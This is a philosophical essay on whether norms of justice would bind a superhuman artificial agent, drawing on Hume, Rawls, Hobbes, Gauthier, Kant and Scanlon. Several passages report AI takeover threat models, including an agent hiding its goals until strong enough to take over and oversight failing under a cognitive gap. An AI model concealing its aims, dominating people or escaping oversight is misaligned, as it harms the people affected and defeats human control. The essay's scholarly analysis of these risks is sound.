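# Whether Justice Would Bind a Superhuman Artificial Agent, and What Could Keep Justice Possible

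## The conditions justice is said to need, and how a superhuman agent could remove them

Philosophers use the term "circumstances of justice" for the background facts that make justice possible and necessary among people. The usual list includes moderate scarcity (there is enough to be worth sharing, but less than people want), limited generosity, and rough equality of power, so that no party can dominate all the others without loss to itself. David Hume gave the classic account in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). John Rawls (1999) restated it in *A Theory of Justice*, in the form most later writers use. Both had human beings in mind, who differ in strength and cleverness only within limits. Even the strongest man has to sleep, and a few weaker people acting together can usually stop him.

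An artificial agent might fall outside those limits. Engineers may one day build a system that plans and acts by itself, outperforms the best humans at nearly everything that matters for achieving its goals, and needs no human help. If justice depends on a balance of strength and need, it is unclear whether norms of fairness and reciprocity would bind such an agent, or what people could claim from it.

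### Justice and kindness

Justice concerns what one party owes another and what the other may therefore claim. Cruise (2020), in *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice*, recalls the old definition of justice from which Hume started, a constant will to give everyone his due. Someone who lends a neighbour money may demand it back, and has a complaint if the neighbour refuses. A beggar who gets a coin from a stranger has received a kindness, and most people would say he cannot demand another if the stranger stops giving. People who live beside a much stronger party have good reason to care whether it owes them anything or they depend on its kindness.

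*The "Progress of the Sentiments" in Hume's Political Philosophy* (Shmidt, 2014) sets out a further difference Hume saw between justice and virtues such as charity, generosity and clemency. He called those virtues "natural" because each act does some good and onlookers approve of it without being taught to. He called justice "artificial" because its benefit comes only when people in general keep to a shared scheme of conduct. A single just act may even do harm, as when a poor man repays a debt to a rich one who will squander the money. Hume therefore had to explain why people would set up such a scheme, and he looked for the explanation in the conditions of human life.

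### Hume's thought experiments

Hume claims that usefulness to the public is the sole origin of justice. He tries to prove this by imagining changes to one feature of the human situation at a time and considering whether justice would still have any use.

Hume imagines nature giving everyone, without work, more than the greediest person could want. Nobody would divide things into mine and yours, since anyone who lost an object to a neighbour could easily get another as good. People already treat air this way, and Hume remarks that a country with plenty of land and little water may have property in water and none in land. He then restores the scarcity and imagines instead that each person cares for every other as much as for himself. Fences would be pointless, and so would promises, since people would already want to help. Families come close to this condition. Religious enthusiasts have tried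 to extend it by holding goods in common, but they gave this up when ordinary selfishness returned.

Hume thinks the opposite extremes also suspend justice. Survivors of a shipwreck may seize whatever will save them, whoever owns it. In a famine, he doubts that anyone would call an equal division of bread a crime, even if a crowd carried it out by force. A good man trapped among ruffians where no law protects him may take any sword he can find, because acting justly would not protect him or anyone else. Hume concludes that justice applies only between the extremes of plenty and desperation, and between those of perfect kindness and perfect malice. Outside these limits, he holds, the obligation itself lapses, not only people's willingness to honour it.

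The case of abundance is the weakest of the four. Tebble (2016), in *On the Circumstances of Justice*, reports an objection from Jonathan Harrison and G. A. Cohen that abundance would make property rules unnecessary, but spiteful people would still need rules to protect them from one another. Tebble adds the example of three religious groups. One must build a certain temple, the second's faith requires that only its own temple stand, and the third forbids temples altogether. Abundant building materials would not settle their dispute. An artificial agent that made goods abundant would therefore remove one reason for property rules, but much of the need for justice would remain.

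Two more of Hume's cases concern the relation between the parties, and they bear most directly on a superhuman agent. In one, he imagines rational creatures who live among human beings but are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or make people feel their resentment, however great the provocation. Hume thinks humanity would require "gentle usage" of them, but justice would not restrain how people treated them. The creatures could own nothing, since they would hold everything by permission, and compassion would be the only check on their masters. Hume would not call this arrangement a society, because society "supposes a degree of equality".

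Hume says that human beings stand in just this position towards animals. He writes that the superiority of Europeans over American Indians "tempted us to imagine" that the same held there, and that the Europeans threw off justice and even humanity. His wording suggests that they were mistaken. He also says that men in many nations have reduced women to something like slavery, but that women commonly use charm to break up the men's alliance and win a share of the rights of society. So even a reader who accepts Hume's principle has grounds to distrust a strong party that claims the principle applies in its favour.

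The other case is a being with no need of company. Hume argues that if people could each survive and reproduce entirely alone, they would be as incapable of justice as of conversation, since mutual forbearance would serve no purpose. These beings lack mutual need, whereas the feeble creatures lack the power to resist. An artificial agent might be able to overpower people and still depend on their work, or need nothing from them and remain open to attack. Scholars disagree about which condition matters to Hume. Cruise, who thinks the standard account misreads him, examines whether it is rough equality of physical power or interdependence.

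### Rawls's list

Rawls presents his version as a summary of Hume's. He says the members of a society share an interest in cooperating, because all of them live better that way than any would alone, but their interests also conflict, because each prefers a larger share of what they produce. They therefore need principles for dividing the product. Rawls sorts the facts that create this need into two groups.

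The objective circumstances concern the setting and the parties' powers. Many people live in the same territory at the same time. Their physical and mental powers are similar enough that no one can dominate the rest. Each is vulnerable to attack, and the others can block anyone's plans by joining forces. Resources are moderately scarce, so cooperation is worthwhile but never yields enough to satisfy every demand.

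The subjective circumstances concern what the parties want and believe. Their needs are similar, or compatible enough for all of them to benefit from cooperation, but each has their own plan of life and thinks their claims deserve to be met. Their knowledge is incomplete, their memory and attention are limited, and anxiety and bias distort their judgement. As a result, they disagree about religion, philosophy and politics, as well as about how to divide the benefits of cooperation.

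Hume's and Rawls's accounts differ, despite Rawls's modesty. Tebble points out that Hume wanted to explain where rules of justice come from and why people approve of keeping them, while Rawls wanted to identify the conditions under which it makes sense to call a society's rules just. Rawls also replaces Hume's condition of limited generosity with disagreement about ends. Even selfless people can clash, as in a story Tebble repeats about perfectly unselfish castaways who each leave all the food for the others and will all starve unless they agree on a division. Rawls grants that saints who agreed on a single ideal would have no disputes about justice, but saints with different ideals may oppose one another as bitterly as anyone. So justice would still be needed even if an artificial agent's makers gave it nothing but goodwill towards people, because the agent could have its own idea of what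 is good for them.

In Rawls's brief formula, the circumstances of justice obtain whenever people make conflicting claims on social advantages under moderate scarcity. The formula omits rough equality of power, which is in his full list. Rough equality may be a strict requirement or just a fact about human beings that Rawls had no reason to imagine otherwise, and the passage does not settle which. He compares justice with physical courage, which people would have no occasion to show if nothing threatened life and limb. Whether a party with no occasion for justice also has no duty of justice is a separate question, and philosophers disagree about it.

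### Three meanings of "bound"

The claim that justice binds an agent can mean that the agent is *obligated*, *compliant* or *answerable*. An obligated agent has a duty of justice, whether or not it acts on it. A compliant agent does what justice requires, whatever its motive. Others can call an answerable agent to account and sanction it for a breach. Among human beings the three often go together, because courts and neighbours usually make people meet their obligations, but they can occur separately. A debtor who has fled abroad, for example, is obligated but does not comply, and for the moment nobody can hold him to account.

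Suppose a powerful artificial agent has promised a town not to divert the river the town drinks from. Some years later, the agent could put the water to good use elsewhere. It leaves the river alone, even though the townspeople could not stop or punish it and have nothing it wants, and no third party would think worse of it for breaking the promise.

This is a case of justice, not merely of good manners. Some readers confine Hume's notion of justice to property, but Cruise shows that in his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume counts promise-keeping among the fundamental rules of justice and calls breaking a promise a private injustice. The agent is compliant but plainly not answerable, and we can't tell from its conduct whether it is obligated. By the reasoning of *Of Justice*, the townspeople look much like the feeble creatures, and the agent's restraint is gentle usage rather than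 justice. A philosopher who thinks that promises hold regardless of the balance of power would reply that the agent has done its duty. If the agent had diverted the river, the town would have lost its water, and the two views would have differed on whether the agent had committed an injustice.

### Capability and power

The superhuman agent in this example is an artificial system that pursues goals by itself and exceeds the best humans at nearly all tasks that matter for getting its way. This definition describes the agent's abilities, but rough equality depends on what the agent controls.

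In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales uses "power" to mean things that help many different agents pursue many different aims, such as money or control over computing or energy technology. A system may be highly intelligent and have very little power in this sense. It may plan better than any general and still depend on chips that people make, an electrical grid that people maintain, and accounts that people can close.

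Capability can turn into power. Bales describes how some expect this to happen. AI systems would become more able than people in many fields and perhaps more numerous, people would place them inside armies and economies, and the systems would then seek more resources because resources help with almost any goal. Bales himself guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably. He concludes that they would need an extremely strong position to disempower humans in the most radical ways, and that the case for their having one is so far speculative.

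Bales also separates the power to do things from power over others, meaning the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. A basketball coach has power over a team that has consented to it, and nobody calls the players disempowered. Bales calls power over others domination when it is illegitimate. Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, he allows that domination can exist even if the stronger party never uses its power. In the town by the river, for example, the agent keeps its word, but the townspeople still live under its power.

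Present systems exceed people in some respects and fall well short in others. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations devoted to computer-checked mathematics certified the proof a day later, and that Alpöge wrote that Claude had far outpaced him towards the end. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist, says in Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* that he doubts any human was about to find it. AI agents do less well at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index, described in El País' *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas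 de software*, tests them on 240 real freelance commissions. In November Claude Fable 5.2 met the required standard on 41.25% of these, compared with 21.25% for Claude Opus 5.5. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents finish, without human intervention, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. The agents remain weak at research judgement and at planning experiments, and work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people must correct. These systems are not superhuman agents, though their scores are rising quickly.

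At present, people hold power over AI systems. Companies decide which systems to train and what they can access, and at OpenAI, by the company's account in TechRadar, human researchers still provide direction and supervision. The question here concerns the reverse arrangement, in which people would hold their rivers and houses by an artificial agent's permission. What people may owe the systems they control is a separate question. Hume mentions a mind far superior to the human mind only in passing, and he does not ask what it would owe its subjects. He writes that in a perfect theocracy, an infinitely intelligent being might wisely give the largest possessions to the most virtuous, a rule that human beings are too ignorant and conceited to apply.

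## The view that justice lapses when one party can dominate

Mutual-advantage theorists hold that the rules of justice are terms that leave each party better off than it would be without an agreement. A party that would do just as well without one has no reason to accept such terms, so on this view it owes the others no justice. In the case of the river, the agent would therefore do the town no injustice by taking the water, though taking it might be cruel.

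The main attraction of this theory, harsh as it sounds, is that it assumes very little about the parties. Most arguments for justice appeal to something the listener already cares about, such as fairness or other people's suffering. A mutual-advantage theorist tries to give a reason to someone who cares about neither. Such a reason would be especially useful with artificial agents, because engineers could build one whose goals have nothing to do with human welfare. That agent might not care that the town is thirsty, but it would still keep its promise if it would lose more by breaking it than it would gain from the water.

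### Hobbes on equality and the common power

*Cooperative Capital Contractarianism* (Davis 2017) traces the problem to Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon challenges Socrates with what he takes to be the common opinion of justice. On this view, people most want to wrong others and get away with it, and most fear suffering wrongs without being able to do any. Those too weak to do the first and avoid the second agree not to wrong one another, and this compromise is justice. A man with the power to do as he pleased would be mad to join them. Glaucon tells of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the king's wife, kill the king and take over the kingdom.

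Thomas Hobbes built a political theory on a similar thought in *Leviathan* (1651). He held that people are nearly equal in strength and ability, in the sense that the weaker can always kill the stronger with a weapon or with help. They want the same scarce things, so without a government they live in a state of war. In that state, each has a right to anything that helps him survive, even other people's bodies, and nothing anyone does is unjust. Nobody can feel safe, so each has reason to seek peace and give up part of his right if the others do the same.

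Hobbes identified justice with keeping valid agreements, and he thought an agreement invalid if either side had good reason to suspect that the other would not keep it. In the state of war, such suspicion is always reasonable. Justice therefore requires a common power, a state strong enough to ensure that people lose more than they gain by breaking their agreements.

Neither step of this argument would hold for a superhuman agent. Davis notes that someone able to dominate others completely would not have to give up any rights, so the agent would lack the ordinary motive for peace. No court or army could punish it for breaking its agreement with the town about the river, so the town would always have grounds to suspect it, and the agreement would be void from the start. The two would remain in a state of war, and justice would bind neither of them. The townspeople would therefore do the agent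 no injustice by sabotaging its machines or lying to it.

Even a valid agreement might protect the town little, because Hobbes did not think that fear invalidates a promise. Davis imagines two farmers, George, who has a stockpile of weapons, and Selma, who has none. George tells Selma that he will let her keep her crops and her life if she helps with his harvest. If no law forbids the bargain, it binds her. By the same reasoning, a town could owe tribute to an agent that had threatened to take its river.

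Some readers find a milder version of the theory in Hume, who thought that people could settle on rules of property and promising before they had a government to enforce them. On this contractarian reading, the rules bind each person because each expects to gain when everyone keeps them, and Hume's feeble creatures have no share in justice because the strong would gain nothing by including them. Cruise rejects this reading. He argues that Hume thought conventions bind people when they solve shared problems in a way that would win approval from an impartial standpoint, and that Hume did not think justice is valuable because it serves self-interest. If Cruise is right, it is doubtful that Hume supports mutual-advantage theory, but the theory does not depend on his authority.

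### Gauthier's argument for keeping agreements

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier gave mutual-advantage theory its most exact form. He tried to show that keeping agreements can be rational for someone who cares only about their own aims, even if nobody punishes them for breaking one.

He faced the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Two parties each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Suppose a party gets 1 if it cheats while the other cooperates, u″ if both cooperate, u′ if both cheat, and 0 if it cooperates while the other cheats, where 1 > u″ > u′ > 0. Each party does better by cheating, whatever the other does, since 1 is more than u″ and u′ is more than 0. If both reason this way, each gets u′, although each would have got u″ if both had cooperated.

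Gauthier asked what kind of agent does best for itself, rather than which act brings the most benefit. A *straightforward maximiser* always does whatever best serves its aims at the moment. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates if, given how likely the others are to do their part, it expects to end up better off than if nobody cooperated. Among cheats, it protects itself by cheating too.

In the first case, everyone can see what kind of agent everyone else is, so nobody cooperates with a straightforward maximiser, who gets u′ every time. A constrained maximiser gets u″ with its own kind and u′ with the rest. If u′ is 1/3, u″ is 2/3 and half the population is constrained, a constrained maximiser averages 1/2, while a straightforward maximiser gets 1/3.

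Real people can hide their intentions to some extent. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, notes that Gauthier therefore gave a second argument for people who are "translucent", meaning that others can make a good but imperfect guess at their dispositions. In this more realistic setting, as Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained*, summarises the result, cooperation remains rational only under some conditions. Three probabilities determine what they are:

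- p is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one will fail to recognise it, while the straightforward one recognises its victim and cheats.
- r is the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population, and so the chance of meeting one.

Both kinds of agent can count on u′ as a baseline. A constrained maximiser adds u″ − u′ whenever it meets and recognises one of its own kind, and loses u′ whenever a cheat deceives it. Its expected payoff is

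u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

A straightforward maximiser adds 1 − u′ whenever it meets and deceives a constrained one, so its expected payoff is

u′ + rq(1 − u′).

Being constrained pays better if the first sum is larger than the second. Subtracting u′ from both and dividing by rq(u″ − u′) gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

The first term on the right measures the temptation to cheat by comparing the gain from cheating with the gain from honest cooperation. The second measures the danger of meeting cheats and grows as constrained maximisers become rarer. With u′ = 1/3, u″ = 2/3 and r = 1/2, the first term is 2 and the second is 1, so p must be more than three times q. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, a constrained maximiser expects about 0.43 and a straightforward one 0.40. If q rises to 0.3, the straightforward maximiser expects more, about 0.43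 compared with 0.42. The required ratio of p to q falls to about 2.1 if nine in ten people are constrained maximisers, and rises to 11 if only one in ten is.

Critics doubt that the argument works even among human beings. Mintoff points out that two constrained maximisers who know each other's dispositions may still fail to cooperate. Each will cooperate if it expects the other to, so each may wait for the other to give it a reason to expect this. He also finds it inconsistent to treat other people's acts as responding to one's own, but their dispositions as fixed. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, similarly argues that the reasoning suits a single rational actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers, and that two rational actors would both choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

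A superhuman agent that arrived among people who keep promises from habit would be in something like Franssen's favourable case. Whether the agent benefited from constraining itself would then depend on whether those people could tell what kind of agent it was.

### An agent that people cannot read

Gauthier uses a single q in his condition because he treats all parties as equally good at reading others and equally hard to read. A superhuman agent might predict people very accurately while they could learn little about its intentions. Its chance of being cheated and its chance of cheating successfully would then be quite different, so the condition would need a separate probability for each.

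An agent that reads people perfectly never falls for a cheat, so the second term disappears. Let e be the chance that a constrained person will cooperate with the agent if it is secretly a straightforward maximiser. The agent does better by being constrained only if

p/e > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′),

which is 2 with the same payoffs as before. But people who cannot distinguish an honest agent from a dishonest one will cooperate with both equally often. So p equals e, and the ratio is 1. The right-hand side is always greater than 1, because exploiting someone pays more than cooperating with them. An agent that nobody can read therefore never gains by being constrained.

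People who understood this would refuse to deal with the agent, and both sides would get 1/3 instead of the 2/3 they could have had. The agent would then have some reason to let people inspect it, if it wanted their cooperation. This incentive weakens as the agent becomes more self-sufficient. If it could get 3/5 alone and still only 2/3 by cooperating, the required ratio would rise from 3 to 15, even under Gauthier's original assumption that both sides read each other equally well. If it could do as well alone as with people, no ratio would be high enough, even if people could read it perfectly. So either the agent's self-sufficiency or people's inability to read it can be enough to make Gauthier's argument fail.

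### Who is left outside

Gauthier admits that a morality based on mutual benefit leaves out animals, the unborn, and people born with disabilities so severe that they cannot contribute. Healthy, hardworking adults could be in the same position relative to a superhuman agent. Even if their work were useful to the agent, they would be left out if dealing with them burdened it more than their work benefited it. They would still owe justice to one another because they would still need one another.

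Gauthier does offer one protection that seems to hold before any bargain. He adapts a principle from John Locke that nobody may make others worse off except to avoid ending up worse off themselves (Lehning 1990, *Right Constraints?*). Whether I have worsened your situation depends on how you would have fared in my absence. The principle therefore appears to forbid an agent from diverting the river, since this leaves the town worse off than if the agent had never existed. But it allows an agent that could cure the town's diseases to leave them uncured, because the agent has only failed to improve the town's situation.

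But Gauthier's reason for accepting the principle is that it makes cooperation possible. An agent that expects to gain nothing from cooperating with the town has no such reason, so the principle doesn't protect the town when it needs protection. Even if the two do expect to cooperate, the weaker side might get very little of the gains.

### Balance of power and comparable minds

Several writers on AI have reached similar conclusions without relying on Gauthier. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) consider an AI agent that is useful to people, wants to preserve itself, and cannot yet overpower them. They think the two sides might strike a mutually beneficial bargain, but that it would probably last only until the agent could take over. They argue that agreements among people tend to work when no party can be sure of winning a fight. Two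 nuclear-armed countries can keep a stable peace if each knows that attacking would lead to its own destruction, but that peace is no longer safe if one finds a reliable way to destroy the other.

They add that an agent weaker than people would have reason to hide its goals until it was strong enough to pursue them. In Gauthier's terms, people would be trying to estimate its disposition when it had most reason to mislead them.

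This argument concerns whether a superhuman agent would comply with a treaty. If it is correct, people should not rely on such a treaty, but the agent could still be wrong to break it. Bengio and colleagues also assume an agent with a strong drive to preserve itself, and their reasoning has less force against one without it. They conclude that people should either not build superhuman agents or first find a way to make them safe by design.

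Rost (2026), who directs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI, asks in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* whether such an agent could be answerable. He argues that theories of government all assume that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds, because citizens have to be able to follow the reasons their rulers give, judge their record, and recognise when an interference is arbitrary.

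Central banks show how oversight works when the gap is small. Most legislators know less about money than central bankers do, but they can check whether inflation is on target with the help of staff economists, question the bank's leaders, and replace them. These controls are fairly independent, so a bank that explains itself badly may still face hostile questions. Rost argues that if the gap became great enough, the controls would fail together, because each requires an overseer who can judge the agent's performance for itself.

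He imagines a superhuman agent that tries to do its job and has a limited constitutional role, which humans must periodically renew and can revoke. He examines this arrangement under six headings, and in four he finds failures caused by the gap in ability itself. Better institutions might deal with two of these, the tendency of the agent's role to grow and the danger of relying on a single system. The other two, he thinks, require new political theory. People could not assess reasons that exceeded human understanding, and they could not effectively contest the decisions of an agent that outperformed them at everything relevant. Being unable to contest its decisions would leave them dominated even if the agent never abused its position.

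Rost anticipates the objection that his premises guarantee his conclusion, since he applies democratic standards to something that by definition exceeds all human beings. He replies that the same standards give varied results for existing institutions, so they do not condemn everything. This only partly answers the objection. He calls a gap "radical" when overseers can no longer judge the agent well enough to sustain the usual controls, so those controls fail by definition. Whether any actual system would reach that point remains open, and his distinction between opaque and incomprehensible reasoning bears on the question. If people cannot follow an agent only because they lack the right tools, researchers may develop them, and one of the two deepest failures would become a technical problem.

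Rost's argument also differs from the mutual-advantage theories of Hobbes and Gauthier. He holds that human beings might lose the means to call an agent to account, but he does not claim, as a mutual-advantage theorist does, that the agent would therefore lose its duties.

### Might, need and the treatment of animals

A defender of the theory can fairly reject the common objection that this further claim makes might right. If might made right, the strong would deserve obedience, and the townspeople would do wrong by resisting. Hobbes holds that nothing is just or unjust between parties with no common power, so the agent has no right to the town's submission.

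The worst difficulty remains despite this answer. A party can change its own obligations by becoming stronger. If the agent needs the town's power station this year, it is bound to leave the river alone. If it builds its own station next year, it breaks no promise, but the duty lapses. In ordinary moral thought, a debtor who no longer needs his creditor still owes the money. Gauthier wants agents to keep agreements that have become inconvenient, and a constrained maximiser resists the temptation to cheat for a single gain. But his case for being that kind of agent rests on the benefits of future cooperation, and it weakens for an agent that no longer needs them.

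A second complaint is that the theory gives least protection to those who need it most. People who can fight back or withhold their labour already have some defence, so claims of justice matter most for those who can do neither. Many societies recognise such claims for infants and severely disabled people. Mutual-advantage theorists can reply that relatives and other allies would resist if anyone harmed them. This may explain why the powerful respect these people's rights, but it makes those rights depend on having allies. If a superhuman agent could overpower all of humanity, people would have no allies strong enough to resist it, except perhaps other artificial agents.

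The usual reply is that justice is only part of morality, and duties of humanity remain where justice lapses. Hume gave this answer for the feeble creatures, and he can do so because he thinks compassion is natural to human beings. The reply is much harder for Gauthier to give, because he tries to derive morality from each agent's own aims, whatever they are. He hopes that people who benefit from working together will come to care about one another, but this depends on a human tendency that an artificial agent need not share. If the agent lacks compassion, Gauthier's theory gives it no reason to be kind to people it cannot use.

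The treatment of animals gives some idea of how well the duties of humanity protect the weak in practice. Animals cannot bargain with people or punish them, but many people still believe they owe animals kindness. They spend considerable sums on pets, and many countries have laws against cruelty. People also raise and slaughter billions of animals a year for food, often in conditions they would call cruel if the animal were a dog. Wild animals suffer even when nobody means to harm them. Bengio and colleagues cite the current mass extinction of species, which human activity is causing. They note that a predator would lose its food supply if it hunted its prey to extinction, but this gives it a reason for restraint only because it needs the prey.

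They think AI is more like an invasive species than a predator. A predator and its prey live in different ways, whereas developers design AI systems to do things that people have traditionally done. An invasive species that outcompetes native species in the same niche can marginalize them or wipe them out. The comparison is suggestive, but it concerns creatures that cannot make or understand promises, so it is little evidence of what an agent would do after making one.

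People would also have some advantages over animals. They can explain what they want and object to how others treat them, and they have some say in what dispositions artificial agents acquire, whereas farm animals never had any say in the dispositions of farmers. Still, the animal case suggests that kindness is least reliable when it requires a large sacrifice, or when the harm is a side effect of something the stronger party wants. Both would be true for the town if an agent needed the river for its own purposes.

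The same case can also be used against mutual-advantage theory. Someone who thinks that a farmer who confines a pig in a crate is being unjust, not just ungenerous, already believes that the powerless can have claims of justice. Mutual-advantage theorists have to say that this person is mistaken or is mislabeling a failure of compassion as an injustice. If they are right, people would have no claims of justice against a superhuman agent and could only ask it for mercy.

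## The view that justice binds any agent able to act on it

Impartialists hold that a rule of justice must be justifiable to everyone it affects, however strong or weak they are. An agent therefore has duties if it can understand a rule, weigh reasons and act on them, regardless of its strength. A flood or a wolf that harms the town does not act unjustly, because it lacks these abilities. A superhuman agent that took the river would act unjustly, provided that a machine can have these abilities, which some philosophers deny.

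Ordinary moral thinking gives the view some support. A man who robs a child is not excused by the child's inability to fight back, and most people think worse of him for it. Impartialists can take this reaction at face value, without appealing to allies who might defend the child.

### Kant on rational beings

Immanuel Kant gave the view its most ambitious form in 1785, arguing that if morality is real, its law must hold with absolute necessity for all rational beings, not only humans. A rule based on facts about human nature, such as people's need for company or their fear of one another, would hold only where those facts did. Kant therefore derived the law solely from the idea of a rational being, meaning one that can act on its own conception of a rule. A being can fit this idea without having a body, being vulnerable or matching others in strength.

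Kant calls an "ought" hypothetical if it depends on something the agent wants. For example, "Keep your promise if you want the town to go on working for you" no longer applies once the agent builds its own power station. A categorical imperative requires an act whatever the agent wants. To test a policy, Kant asks whether the agent could will that everyone adopt it. If everyone broke promises when it suited them, nobody would believe a promise, and the policy would defeat itself. A powerful agent might propose a narrower policy of breaking promises only to those who cannot retaliate. But if every strong party did this, the weak would never believe a promise from the strong, so the town would not have believed this agent's promise. A familiar weakness of the test is that an ingenious agent can try to describe its policy more narrowly still.

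Kant adds that a perfectly good or "holy" will, such as God's, would follow the same law without experiencing it as a command. Human beings experience the law as an "ought" because they often want something other than what it requires. A holy will already wills what the law requires, so Kant does not apply "ought" to it or describe such a being as obliged. This would not put the town at greater risk of injustice, because an agent with a holy will could not wrong it.

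For Kant, a will is holy only if nothing can pull it away from the law, so an artificial agent would not have a holy will merely because it felt no hunger, fear or envy. An agent built to do as much computing as possible has an aim that could lead it to take the river, even if it felt nothing. The law would be a command for that agent as much as for a greedy landowner. Training an agent to keep every promise would not give it a holy will either, since different training might have made it break them. Whether recognising the law would also move the agent to obey it is a separate question.

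### Rawls's veil and the natural duties

Rawls wanted principles as impartial as Kant's that did not rest on a theory of pure reason. He imagines people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents, strength or idea of a good life. Because no one knows who is strong or who is better able to wait, no one can threaten the others or hold out for better terms. Everyone has the same information, so they all find the same arguments persuasive and have no basis for bargaining. Rawls likewise denies that "to each according to his threat advantage" is a conception of justice at all.

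One can extend the veil to a superhuman agent by supposing that the parties do not know whether they will be the agent or one of several thousand villagers downstream. Rawls thinks they would be cautious and judge each rule by its worst position, so they would reject a rule that let the strongest take all the water. A party that cared only about the average outcome would usually reject it too. It would accept the rule only if the agent's gain exceeded the villagers' combined losses, which might happen if the agent's interests were enormous.

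Rawls also recognises "natural duties", which, as Lister (2010) explains in *Justice and Reciprocity*, hold between moral persons whatever they have promised and whether or not they share institutions. The natural duty of justice requires everyone to comply with just institutions, and to help set them up where they are missing if the burden is not too great. This last condition excuses a poor farmer from a good deal, but would excuse a superhuman agent from very little, since founding a fair water authority might take it almost no effort. However, Lister notes that Rawls recognises no duty to divide wealth fairly outside shared institutions. A town that shared no institutions with the agent could therefore demand that it help create some, but not that it hand over a fair share of its wealth in the meantime.

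### Scanlon's test and the river

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would break any set of rules for general conduct that nobody could reasonably reject. There is no veil of ignorance, so everyone knows who they are, but each is looking for rules that others with the same aim could also accept. To test an act, one compares the strongest objection any person has to a principle permitting it with the strongest objection any person has to a principle forbidding it. If the objection to permitting the act is stronger, the person who has it can reasonably reject the permission. Scanlon compares these objections one person at a time, so many people's small inconveniences do not add up to outweigh one person's death.

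He requires the agreement to be unforced. In an earlier essay, he explained that this rules out agreements that people accept because they are in a weak bargaining position, as well as those they accept under threat. A party that gets better terms because it can hold out longer has therefore not shown that those terms are reasonable.

Suppose a superhuman agent wants all the water in a river to cool its computers. The people downstream drink the water and irrigate with it. They cannot resist, and this time the agent has promised them nothing. To justify taking the water, the agent would need a principle such as "anyone may take the whole of a shared water supply if this helps their projects". A family downstream could object that under this principle they would have to leave their home or die of thirst. If a principle forbade taking water that others need to live, the agent would have to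 build elsewhere, cool its machines with air, or compute more slowly. Those burdens are much smaller than the family's. The family can therefore reasonably reject the agent's principle, and the diversion is wrong. The agent's ability to take the water anyway is not a reason for or against the diversion.

If the computers ran a medical service that kept people alive elsewhere, those people would have objections as strong as the family's. Scanlon's test might then permit the diversion, but probably only if the agent first piped in other water or resettled the town at its own expense. If the agent has no welfare, it may have no personal objection, in which case only the objections of the people it serves would count in favor of the diversion.

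A sceptic may argue that judging which objections are reasonable already requires moral views. This argument has some force in close cases, such as dividing a river that is almost enough for everyone, but weighing thirst against slower computing is not a close case. An agent with strange aims is a harder problem, because Scanlon measures objections by the reasons people have for wanting things, and it is hard to say how much reason an agent has to want, for instance, ever more digits of pi.

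### Rough equality or moral personality

A superhuman agent would expose a tension in Rawls's theory. Rawls lists rough equality among the circumstances of justice, but he bases people's claim to equal justice on moral personality, the capacity to form a conception of one's own good and to have a sense of justice. The townspeople would lose rough equality when the agent arrived, but they would keep their moral personality. If justice requires rough equality, questions of justice would no longer arise between them and the agent, but if moral personality is enough, the agent would owe them equal justice.

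Rawls's veil of ignorance does not remove the difficulty. It hides almost every particular fact from the parties, but they know that the circumstances of justice hold in their society, so they choose principles for a world in which no one can dominate everyone else.

Brian Barry, whose criticisms Lister recounts, objected that if justice has to benefit every party, the weak may have to accept deeply unjust rules to give the strong a reason to take part. Allan Gibbard suggested that Rawls occupies a middle position, in which people treat well those who treat them well, out of principle rather than calculation. Barry replied that this position, like Gauthier's theory, still leaves out people too severely disabled to benefit others. Rawls's starting point invites the criticism because, according to *Citizenship Ability and Contribution*, he takes citizens to be people who contribute productively,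 in the labour market or through reproductive labour, and assumes that everyone's capacities fall within the normal range.

Allen Buchanan contrasted "justice as reciprocity" with "subject-centred" justice. On a subject-centred view, beings have basic rights because of characteristics such as having needs or being able to act on reasons, whether or not they can benefit or harm others. *The Limits of Reciprocity* (Schmidtz 2012) quotes Buchanan's further objection that, under justice as reciprocity, we cannot even ask whether a society chose its framework for cooperation justly. Who counts as a contributor depends on that choice. A labourer who cannot read is useful on a farm and much less useful in an office. If a superhuman agent rebuilt the economy to run faster than people could follow, nearly everyone would stop being a contributor. A subject-centred theorist can call this an injustice,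 but a strict reciprocity theorist would first have to know who was still useful afterwards.

Martha Nussbaum also criticises the Kantian side of Rawls, because a person with a serious mental impairment may lack one or both of the capacities that make up moral personality. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), she argues that contract theories conflate the question of who designs a society's principles with the question of whom those principles are for. For example, an agent might be the only party able to design a continental water system, but this would not make it the only party whose interests the system had to respect.

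Some of this criticism is too hard on Rawls. Lister points out that Rawls took moral personality to be sufficient for a claim to justice, not necessary. In 1963 Rawls had already said that people owe justice to those capable of a sense of justice, without requiring that the recipients be able to retaliate or benefit anyone. Samuel Freeman adds that Rawls always used "mutual benefit" to mean benefit compared with a fair baseline, rather than with what each could seize. These replies show fairly clearly that Rawls would have sided with the town, but they do not explain why rough equality is on his list.

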